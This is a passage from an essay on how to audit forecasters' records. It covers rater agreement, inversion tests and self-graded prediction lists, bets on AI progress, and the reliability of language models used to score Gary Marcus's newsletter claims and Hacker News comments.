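Karnofsky wanted to know how well people who aren't famous for predicting the distant future can predict it. In 2022 he asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb ignored their fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. Paid contractors then scored hundreds of predictions. According to Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a prediction got two points for "unambiguously right", one for "ambiguous or near miss" and none for "unambiguously wrong".

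Karnofsky left out the middle category and calculated the hit rate by dividing the number of right predictions by the total number of right and wrong ones. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous predictions and count near misses as wrong. The table gives Arb's counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead, with the hit rate under three ways of treating the middle category.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, middle left out | Hit rate, middle counted as wrong | Hit rate, middle counted as right |
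|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% | 83% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Heinlein ranks last whether or not near misses count as hits, but Asimov beats Clarke only if they do. The scoring choice makes the largest difference for Asimov's technology predictions, where there are twice as many near misses as wrong predictions. A reader given Karnofsky's figure of 73% would think Asimov was usually right, while a reader given 48% would think he was right about half the time.

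Luu's own figure would fall between the figure we get by leaving out the middle category and the one we get by counting it all as wrong. Nobody can calculate it from these counts, because Arb put near misses, where the forecaster was slightly off, in the same category as ambiguous predictions, where we can't tell what the forecaster meant. An auditor should record the two separately, count near misses as misses, leave ambiguous predictions out of the hit rate, and report how many there were of each.

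Luu also disagreed with some of the predictions in the "right" column. A few said only that something "may well" happen, and one was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport.

Arb expected to have made mistakes and offered to pay $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed after a complaint. One reader objected that Arb had rated Heinlein "right" for predicting that a single electronic brain would control all aircraft across the continent. Arb had given him credit for things like autopilot. It agreed that the rating was wrong, changed it to "ambiguous", and paid, though the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

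The same reader also challenged a verdict against Heinlein, who wrote in 1949 that we would have space travel in much less than fifty years. Arb had marked this wrong, although Sputnik went up eight years after he wrote it. Arb kept its verdict because the surrounding passage, in which a couple discuss visiting an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, shows that Heinlein meant space travel for ordinary people. A rater who saw only the extracted sentence would have got it wrong, so raters should always see the surrounding paragraph.

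Offering readers a bounty for mistaken verdicts is cheap and catches real errors. But readers mostly check verdicts that annoy them, so if they are all fans of the forecaster, most corrections will favour him. An audit of Zitron would need complaints from both his fans and his critics.

### Measuring rater agreement

Rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict, corrected for chance. The correction matters because two people who never read the predictions would still agree quite often. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which Lim used to compare the fact-checkers:

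κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of predictions on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "true" and "false". Suppose Frank and Grace grade 50 predictions by the same commentator.

| | Grace: true | Grace: false |
|---|---|---|
| Frank: true | 5 | 5 |
| Frank: false | 5 | 35 |

The two raters agree on 40 of the 50 predictions, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each rater says "true" 20% of the time. By chance, they would both say "true" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the predictions and both say "false" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

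That kappa is low, even though the raters agree on 80% of the predictions. They agree mostly because they both often say "false". Of the 15 predictions that at least one of them called true, they agree on only five. If they had agreed on 20 true and 20 false predictions instead, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.60. Auditors should therefore expect high raw agreement when a commentator is nearly always wrong or nearly always right, and should not treat it as strong evidence that the ratings are reliable.

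Kappa in this form treats all disagreements equally. On a five-point scale, two raters who choose "true" and "weakly true" disagree much less than two who choose "true" and "false", and weighted kappa accounts for this. When there are many raters and some ratings are missing, statisticians often use Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same principle.

For the 2019 study, Armstrong reported the standard deviation of the votes on each prediction rather than kappa. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half said true and half said false. The average was 0.97. It would have been about 1.5 if the raters had given the same mix of verdicts at random, so they agreed a good deal more than chance but were far from unanimous.

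The raters disagreed most about Kurzweil's prediction that a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue, since computing would be everywhere. People could reasonably differ on what "everywhere", "rarely" and "issue" mean. The raters were unanimous on only five predictions, all of them false and most of them about virtual reality. It's better to keep the disputed predictions and show how the votes fell, because counting only the unanimous ones would have given Kurzweil a score of zero out of five.

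Agreement probably depends more on how the question is worded than on how good the raters are. FutureSearch wrote forecasting questions designed to be unambiguous, then had three AI agents resolve them, with a fourth to break ties. Checked against an expert's answers to 100 questions, the system made four errors. When Spicer had a language model grade a newspaper article by Asimov, the model gave the same score as Arb on only seven of the ten predictions that both had found. Ten is a tiny sample, but Asimov wasn't writing for a grader, and neither are Zitron and Marcus.

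Raters also have to work separately for their agreement to be informative. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had the impression, based on 33 statements that had a second opinion, that the Youtopia volunteers agreed with one another more than Armstrong's nine raters did. But the Youtopia volunteers entered second opinions in the same table as the first ones, so they could probably see the first opinion.

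### Blind raters, written rules and opposed views

Adding raters reduces random errors, but not a bias they all share. Luu makes this complaint about Armstrong's volunteers, who came largely from LessWrong and related communities. He thinks the most popular comments on such forums are often plainly wrong.

One remedy is to hide the author's name from the raters. Armstrong's raters didn't work blind, because he had recruited them to assess Kurzweil. Luu didn't either, and Karnofsky mentions no blinding in his account of Arb. Hiding Zitron's identity would be difficult because his style is recognizable within a sentence. Someone would have to rewrite each prediction in neutral language, and a second person would have to check that the new version kept every condition.

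It would also help to mix in predictions by other people. A commenter on Armstrong's account of his method suggested comparing Kurzweil's predictions with those in a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future by psychic means. McMoneagle's predictions included how much memory an average computer would have in 2008 and a cure for most cancers by then. The commenter wanted a control group, but shuffling the two lists together would also keep the raters from knowing whose prediction they were grading.

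Another remedy is to write the resolution rule before anyone looks up the outcome. Armstrong did this only partly. He told his raters to count a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, and never to let ambiguity help the forecaster. His example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to refer to the attacks of September 2001 but could equally have meant a film of Tolkien's book. But he let each rater decide what words like "most" and "routinely" meant, and they decided after 2009, knowing what the world looked like.

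Kurzweil, for example, predicted that cables would be disappearing by 2009 because computer accessories would be wireless. A written rule might be that the prediction was true if more than half of the keyboards, mice and printers sold in the United States that year were wireless. One person should write the rule without checking the sales figures, and another should look them up. Anyone who thinks half is the wrong threshold can then say so without also having to argue about the verdict.

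It is harder to write the scoring rule without knowing the outcome when the prediction is about AI, because people qualified to write the rule have usually seen the news. The auditor could ask someone who doesn't follow the industry to write it, or write a strict rule and a lenient one and score the prediction under both.

The last remedy is to choose raters who disagree about the commentator. None of these studies did so deliberately, although Arb's bounty let hostile readers complain. For Zitron, an auditor could pair a paying subscriber to his newsletter with a regular on r/accelerate. Both would probably mark his prediction about Gemini's users as a miss, but they might never agree on whether Meta was "dying". If they graded 40 predictions, agreed that 6 were true and 22 false, and split on the other 12, the auditor could report a hit rate of between 15% and 45%. That range is wide, but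 neither side could easily claim that the other had rigged it.

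## Yearly prediction lists and bets

Some commentators publish dated predictions and score them after the deadlines pass. An auditor who uses such a list can't select only the failures, because the commentator fixed the sample before anyone knew the outcomes. But the commentator also chose how hard the predictions would be, and usually grades them.

### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, Marcus tweeted seven short predictions. Around the end of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money" in *Review of past predictions*, with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka scored each prediction from 0 to 1, for a total of 3.25 out of 7.

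| Prediction | Marcus's reason for calling it right | Habryka's view | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | There are many such models | There were at least 20 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Changes were incremental and GPT-5 never came | Reasoning models were a massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | There is a price war | True enough | 1 |
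| Very little moat for anyone | There is very little moat | Unclear, since the leading companies stayed in the lead | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | There is still none | Clearly true | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Far more limited than most people expected | Among the fastest of any technology in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Modest at best, and most companies lost money | Nvidia and others made enormous profits, and few companies shared them | 0.1 |

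Habryka thought someone could reasonably argue for a score of 4 out of 7, but that 5 would be a stretch. He and the other grader scored the same seven predictions, so the gap between their scores doesn't come from choosing different predictions.

### The inversion test

Habryka stated the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted events better. This helps because people who read a vague prediction alone tend to look for events that match it. When they see the opposite next to it, they also have to look for events that don't.

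The test works well on "no robust solution to hallucinations", because the opposite is that somebody found a robust solution in 2024, and nobody did. But if an auditor had chosen "hallucinations will become much rarer" as the opposite, both predictions could have been true. A similar problem arose when Marcus offered the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman a bet on Suleyman's claim that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated". According to Marcus's account, which Nieman Lab quotes, Suleyman meant that models would still get things wrong 20% of the time. By that definition, he and Marcus could both have been right.

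The opposite of "7–10 GPT-4-level models" is fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka used a list of models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, though he admits that computing power is an imperfect measure of ability. The list had 20 models from 11 companies, so the prediction was wrong even counting one model per company. Marcus objected that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised to hear they would become common. Marcus would have won if the opposite had been defined as "GPT-4 will have few rivals".

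One commenter replied that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens of such models since mid-2023, so 7–10 looked low to them. The commenter added that Marcus would have got the point for writing "7 or more". For a numerical prediction, an auditor should use the exact negation as the opposite, which gives the same verdict as checking the number. Marcus's range was a miss. Whether he deserves credit for the direction depends on what other people expected at the time, which the inversion test doesn't measure.

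The choice of what counts as a prediction's opposite matters most for words like "modest". Habryka defined the opposite of modest adoption as adoption either close to zero or among the fastest in American history. This was generous to Marcus, since anything in between would have counted as modest, but Habryka still marked the prediction false because every corporation seemed to be trying to adopt AI. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI without getting the return they expected, and that "proofs of concept are not adoption". His prediction would have scored better if the opposite had been "most large companies will come to depend on AI".

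Another commenter cited surveys in which business use of AI was growing by between 38% and 78% a year. But if 5% of firms use AI and the number grows by 78%, only about 9% use it a year later. "Lasting" is also hard to score, because nobody could know at the end of 2024 which uses would last, so an auditor could have left this prediction open.

### GPT-5 and the profits

Marcus called Habryka's grading uncharitable and biased. He was most annoyed at getting no credit for his GPT-5 prediction. He said that nearly everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, while he had taken a risk by saying it wasn't. The evidence partly supports him. In January 2024, a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at 76%, but it didn't come out until August 2025.

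But Marcus's main claim was "no massive advance", followed by a mention of GPT-5 in brackets that also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5. As one commenter pointed out, the verdict shouldn't depend on what OpenAI calls its models. An auditor could split the prediction in two and give Marcus half a point for the absence of GPT-5, which would raise his total to 3.75. The other half depends on how much the reasoning models of 2024 mattered, and their later success makes Habryka's view look stronger than it did when he wrote.

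A third commenter suggested a wording that would have avoided the argument: no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4, through larger-scale training, as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, though the commenter thought few people they knew would have disagreed with it at the time.

Marcus said that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits by including Nvidia. Marcus meant the companies that make models, the natural reading of a list about models. But most of those companies were losing money, so seven to ten of them had little profit to split. A strict grader could mark the prediction wrong because it overestimated profits.

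Marcus made other predictions too, and he admits in his review that several failed. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion, and he writes that he was "flat out wrong about investors". He had also overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024. These failures don't affect his score of seven out of seven, because he described those seven predictions as "perhaps the core set" only after the year was over. A yearly list fully solves the sampling problem only if the commentator says in advance that it is the list to score.

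### Marcus's lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, or 94%.

Some of the 17 predictions were nearly certain to come true, such as the one that copyright lawsuits would continue all year. In three others, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would persist in generative AI. He listed these separately, but it is hard to imagine one proving wrong without the others. His prediction that there would be no AGI in 2025 is more informative, because Elon Musk had predicted the opposite.

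So is the prediction that no single system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks that Marcus had set out with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, also judged this correct, which matters because Taylor wasn't grading her own work. (She did grade one of her own predictions, and marked it false because she had underestimated the models.)

The 94% covers only the high-confidence predictions. If Marcus also scored the other eight, readers could check whether the predictions he was surer of came true more often. He predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year major AI companies' valuations started to fall. Neither "could well be" nor "start" is easy to score, but in his list for 2026 he still wrote that valuations might rise before they fell.

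The list for 2026 is shorter, and parts of it are vaguer. Marcus predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the year of the peak bubble. He defined the peak by what people will say in hindsight, not by prices, so the American stock market's record high in October 2026 does not count against him. He also predicted that his predictions would be less accurate than the year before, because the field had become more open to new ideas. That prediction will be correct if he scores worse in 2026 than in 2025.

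The creator of *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a prediction market on Manifold, found Marcus's verdicts on his own predictions for 2024 "somewhat debatable" and didn't want anyone to score their own predictions. A language model seemed a poor judge of whether language models still make stupid errors, and a poll of traders would let them vote on questions they had bet on. The creator settled on resolving the questions by "general consensus" and promised not to bet.

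### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded a company that has sold tens of millions of cleaning robots. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050.

Brooks labels each prediction. NET 2028 means "no earlier than 2028", BY 2028 means it will happen by then, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", or not before 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He has never changed the wording of the original predictions, so anyone can regrade them.

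A NET ("no earlier than") prediction gives only the earliest date for an event, so it can't be wrong because the date is too early. Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, but "no earlier than 2020" would have been right too. Choosing 2027 did carry a greater risk of being wrong, and Brooks recalls that some people took "great offense" at his pessimism.

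When he gave both labels, he could be wrong in either direction. He predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, but no earlier than 2022. He was right about the earliest date but wrong about the latest, because both companies in the business had paused their flights.

In mid-2026, Brooks scored seven more of his predictions before their dates arrived, leaving 19 open (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). One of the seven was that driverless taxis would not be operating in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, was in five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, so Brooks is very likely to be right. An auditor should still leave the prediction open until 2028, because waiting does no harm.

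To score that prediction, Brooks also relaxed his definition of driverless. He had originally meant cars that drive themselves, but he decided to count Waymo's cars even though they sometimes get instructions from people in a control centre. This made it easier for him to be wrong. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo appears to offer such a service already. Brooks has probably missed by several years under the relaxed definition, but he could still be right under the strict one. He calls this kind of case "hemming and hawing". An outside auditor would choose one definition and use it for both predictions.

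Brooks also graded himself generously on language models. In his 2018 table, he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He now counts this prediction as a success because language models became famous in 2023, though he says he had no idea what the next big thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, as his own explanation of how they work makes clear. A strict grader would leave the prediction open for another year.

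Brooks is now retiring his long tables and will also track five predictions about the decade to 2036. These will be harder to grade. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands", and graders may disagree about what counts as pathetic.

### The State of AI Report grades itself

The same rules for self-grading should apply to people who aren't skeptics. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition as hits, partials or misses. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition.

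| Predictions | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count as misses | Partials count as half | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2025 report | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All since 2018 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The report grades its own predictions, so it warns readers to treat partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion". The warning matters more for the latest year, when half the verdicts were partial, than for earlier years, when only 8 of 59 were.

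The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives reasons for its grades, so readers can check them. It gave a partial to the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain American elections in 2026, but the November elections had not yet taken place, so the prediction should have stayed open. On the same evidence, Marcus's prediction that AI would become an election issue in 2026 already seemed likely to prove correct, because he didn't say that it would change any results.

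Older verdicts are also inconsistent, with different scores given for almost the same reason. The 2023 report predicted that someone would investigate a generative AI media company over misuse during the 2024 American election. This was marked a partial, worth half a point, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". Another prediction from that year, that a group would spend over $1 billion training one model, was marked a miss and got no points, with the comment "let's give it another year".

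Marcus's 94% and the State of AI Report's 48% don't show that he is the better forecaster. The report favors predictions of unusual events, such as a company reaching a certain value within a year, and notes that a list without them would score well but be uninformative. Many of Marcus's 17 predictions were that something unusual would not happen.

### What a bet adds

People who bet on a prediction have to agree on its terms, can name a neutral judge, and lose something if they are wrong. A bet between the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor shows how much this can help.

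In June 2022, image generators often got the parts of a scene right but combined them wrongly. A model asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, for example, might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected this to improve within months. Vitor thought truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best model could get at least three of them exactly right, with ten attempts at each. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

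Three months later, Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory using pictures from Google's Imagen. The model didn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional raters look at the pictures. They passed only one, finding that the llama had no clear bell on its tail and that the red basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim. The later results come from his *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

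| Date | Model | Who graded | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Surge | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander | 5 of 5 |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Without outside graders, Alexander would have recorded the win in 2022, based on pictures that neutral raters mostly failed. His prediction came true by 2025, but it took longer than the few months he had originally expected.

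In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them, and Marcus had stayed out of the bet for this kind of reason. When he tried new prompts, including one with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, the same model failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported that it failed on a harder prompt of his own.

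Marcus is right that five prompts can't show general mastery. But Vitor had agreed to them as a fair test of his own prediction, and he lost. The bet would have been better if a third party had written new prompts on the final day. Marcus offered Alexander another bet, that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. They would need to define "easy" first, perhaps as a stranger finding five failures within an hour.

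### Marcus's own bets

Two of Marcus's bets have clear deadlines, and both are still open. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks by then. The tasks include writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing Pulitzer-quality books. A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) had already listed the programming and proof tasks in an offer to Musk, so Marcus has kept at least some of his tests fixed for years.

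If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if AI falls short, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If Brundage cares only about the money, he should accept those odds only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. But both men have promised to donate their stake whoever wins, so the loser mainly gives up the choice of charity. Since the penalty for being wrong is mostly embarrassment, the odds are weak evidence of how sure either man is. At one point, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

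His other bet, with Nathan Young, is about Waymo and Tesla robotaxis. The Metaculus question *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) closes on 31 December 2026. Both bets show that Marcus is willing to be tested, but neither counts toward his hit rate until it is settled.

### A lost bet on a crash

A bet on an AI crash shows how the terms can differ from what a skeptic believes. In May 2025, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that Remmelt would win $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it didn't. They defined a crash as at least two of these three events:

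- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

By early 2026, both AI companies had passed their thresholds for both years. Remmelt could no longer win, even if share prices fell later that year, so Abramovitch asked for payment.

But Remmelt had put his chance of winning at about a quarter. At that probability, he would gain $2,500 on average, so the bet made sense to him even though he would probably lose. His 25% adds 0.06 to the sum of squared gaps and Abramovitch's 4% adds 0.002, so Abramovitch forecast better here, though Remmelt doesn't look reckless.

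Remmelt had also written that a crash would most likely hit investment, while customers might keep paying. All three conditions measured revenue, so the bet barely tested the crash he thought most plausible. He and Abramovitch chose revenue because it was public and easy to verify. An auditor should record the revenue bet as lost and treat his separate prediction, that a crash is likely by 2029, as unresolved.

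### People who don't bet

Bets test only people willing to make them, and only on questions where someone disagrees with them. Musk never answered Marcus's offers, so his forecasts of superhuman AI have no betting record. Bryan Caplan's perfect score came partly from choosing which bets to accept. Someone may refuse a bet because they can't afford the stake, dislike gambling or don't trust the judge. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a commentator doubts their prediction, and an auditor shouldn't score it as a miss.

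In 2022, Marcus offered to bet that he could still find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. Instead, Alexander published five predictions with probabilities, including a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. Someone will have to judge which errors are embarrassing, but an auditor can then use the 66% to calculate a Brier score without anyone having to bet against it.

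## Scoring a whole archive with language models

Gary Marcus's yearly lists contain a few dozen predictions, which he chose himself. His newsletter contains thousands of claims, and checking them at five minutes each would take one person more than a month of full-time work. A language model can read the whole newsletter in hours for the price of a good dinner. The auditor then doesn't need to draw a sample, but does need to measure how often the model misreads a post or misjudges an outcome.

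### The Marcus claims dataset

In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt collected the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and had language models extract every claim that looked testable. They found 2,218, nearly five per post, and scored them against the evidence available on 2 March 2026.

Goldblatt ran two automated pipelines. In one, Claude rated each claim as supported, contradicted or something in between. In the other, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and checked those against documents that AI companies had published. Goldblatt calls the combination a "hybrid reconciliation", but he said in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced by Frontpage, that his headline figures come from Claude's verdicts and that he used ChatGPT's as a conservative cross-check. The pipelines agreed on the clearest groups, such as claims about security flaws and about the bubble, and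 disagreed on edge cases. If the themes cover the whole dataset, they average 13 or 14 claims each, so agreement about a theme doesn't confirm every verdict within it.

Goldblatt concluded that Marcus is more right than wrong on claims that can be checked, and does best when he points to a specific technical fault. Claude marked 57% of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of his 63 claims about a bubble as contradicted. These percentages count different verdicts, so they can't be compared directly. Goldblatt also told the Frontpage commenters that the evidence goes most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning is hitting a wall, and that Marcus made these claims more often as the contrary evidence grew.

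It isn't obvious how a claim about the bubble could already be contradicted in March 2026. One commenter, latexr, doubted that Marcus had ever said everything would crash by then. Where he gave no date, the right verdict is "open", and Claude may have scored some open claims as misses. The cut-off date also matters. Eight months later, Marcus (2026) ran a headline about markets losing $2.5 trillion in a day, and a model scoring the same 63 claims that week might have scored them more favorably.

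A commenter who defended Marcus said the data showed him becoming more accurate every year. Another, atleastoptimal, thought this was because he had learned to criticize language models only where most people already agreed with him. It may also be because the models scored a claim from 2022 against nearly four years of later evidence, but a claim from February 2026 against only a few weeks of it. If Marcus wrote in 2022 that current models couldn't do something, and newer models could do it by 2024, a careless grader will mark him wrong even though his description was accurate when he wrote it.

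### Objections to the verdicts

Goldblatt discloses that no human verified the verdicts, and that omission drew the most complaints on Frontpage. He replied that the dataset is public and that he would like to hear about any errors. latexr answered that Goldblatt was asking critics to do the work he had skipped. Publishing the data lets anyone check it, but Goldblatt could have checked a hundred random claims himself in about a day.

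Another commenter, dvt, found records in the files that gave a claim's date, type, target and verdict, but no reasoning or source. One claim marked as supported was that Tesla's names for its driving software mislead customers and so potentially cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that there is evidence for this, including investigations by the American road-safety regulator, but admitted that the dataset shows none of it. He called the dataset closer to "a structured first draft" than a final verdict.

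AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes the links that Goldblatt's dataset lacks and gives dated evidence for each verdict. But by September 2026 it had settled only five forecasts, one of them a hit. It also selects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% hit rate is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

Goldblatt's better defence is that the overall distribution is informative even if any single verdict is arguable. This is true if Claude's errors are random. But if Claude tends to accept any plausible complaint about hallucinations, all 120 verdicts are biased in the same direction, and scoring more predictions won't remove that bias.

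dvt also objected to ChatGPT's sources, asking why OpenAI's blog would ever confirm a claim that OpenAI is bad. Company documents are lopsided evidence. If a company admits a flaw, that strongly supports Marcus, but if it doesn't mention one, the flaw may still exist. ChatGPT's cross-check will therefore miss some of his successes, probably most often when he writes about how companies behave.

Goldblatt himself thinks the main weakness is that a language model is scoring claims about language models, and he had no fully satisfactory answer to this. Claude may be too generous to AI because of how Anthropic trained it, or too harsh because it repeats criticisms that were common in its training text, some of which Marcus wrote. Using ChatGPT as well guards against the quirks of one company's model, but not against mistakes that both models learned from the same internet text. If Marcus is right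 that these models are unreliable, even the scores in his favor need checking.

### What a count of claims leaves out

Many of the supported claims are not predictions. The commenter cortesi listed several on Frontpage, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is presumably a complaint about an AI-generated picture. Another is a definition of sentience, with the assertion that a Google chatbot doesn't have it. Neither fits the template "This was false if ___ by ___". The records have a field for the claim's time horizon, so an auditor could score only the claims with a deadline, but the field is empty in the two records that dvt quoted.

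The commenter logicprog thought most of Marcus's individual claims were correct but obvious, and that he used them to support much larger ones, such as that the industry would collapse. Someone else suggested linking claims into chains and giving less credit for a true claim that supports a false one. But a true claim is still true when somebody draws a bad conclusion from it, and a grader would have to decide which claims support which.

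A simpler approach is to leave the verdicts unchanged and give more weight to the claims a commentator emphasizes. Titles are a reasonable guide to emphasis because writers rarely put minor claims in them. Marcus, for example, put several of his main theses in the title of *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*.

Suppose an invented skeptic, Heidi, makes 100 distinct claims, and the auditor counts how many of her post titles are about each subject.

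| Subject | Claims | True | Share of claims true | Share of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | 80 | 64 | 80% | 40% |
| Company results | 15 | 6 | 40% | 20% |
| A market collapse | 5 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

A plain count gives Heidi 70%. Weighting each subject by its share of titles gives her 0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.4 × 0%, or 40%. The next table shows how both scores change if her claims about a collapse turn out differently.

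| Claims about a collapse | Plain count | Weighted by titles |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 70% | 40% |
| Still open, so left out | 74% | 67% |
| All true | 75% | 80% |

The plain count rises by only five points when Heidi's best-known idea goes from completely wrong to completely right. "More right than wrong" has the same problem as a summary of Marcus's record. His 63 claims about the bubble make up less than 3% of the dataset, so the total would hardly change even if all of them turned out wrong. When a commenter objected to the overall percentage for a similar reason, Goldblatt agreed that it was "a distraction".

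An auditor who chose the weights after seeing the verdicts could give Heidi any weighted score from 0% to 80%, so the auditor should count the titles before seeing the verdicts. Someone who only wants to know whether to believe Heidi about a software fault should ignore both totals and use her 80% score on software faults.

### Extracting the claims

A model that misreads a post will judge the wrong claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets out three tests for extracted claims. The source text must imply each claim, the claims together must cover everything checkable in the text, and each claim must keep the context it needs.

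Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate lost context with a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest called John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find him opposing rules for AI and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson propose that missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. In an archive about AI, restoring the date will often change the verdict, because "models can't do this" may be true one year and false the next.

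Their own system, Claimify, first removes anything nobody could verify. It then drops any sentence whose meaning readers would probably disagree about, and splits the rest into separate claims. Dropping ambiguous sentences is a sensible default for an audit too, as long as the auditor publishes the dropped sentences. According to *DecMetrics* (2025), a system that skips the first step and treats everything as verifiable will also extract examples and hypotheticals, and may unfairly mark a text down for them. Judging by cortesi's list, though, unverifiable claims probably helped Marcus's score.

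There is also no natural point to stop splitting sentences into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can become two claims, and that further splitting eventually produces "California exists". The figure of 2,218 therefore depends partly on how finely the models split Marcus's sentences, and finer splitting tends to add claims that are safely true.

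### Ten-year-old comments on Hacker News

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a language model to grade hundreds of Hacker News commenters. For *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025), he collected the 30 articles on the site's front page for each day of December 2015. He gave GPT-5.1 each article with its comments and asked it to research what had happened since, then grade the commenters. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58. Karpathy then combined each person's grades and ranked the commenters.

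He took every front page from a whole month, so he couldn't favour anyone. But he didn't prompt the model to separate predictions from other remarks. He also asked it for a "most prescient" and a "most wrong" comment in every discussion, even those where nobody had predicted anything.

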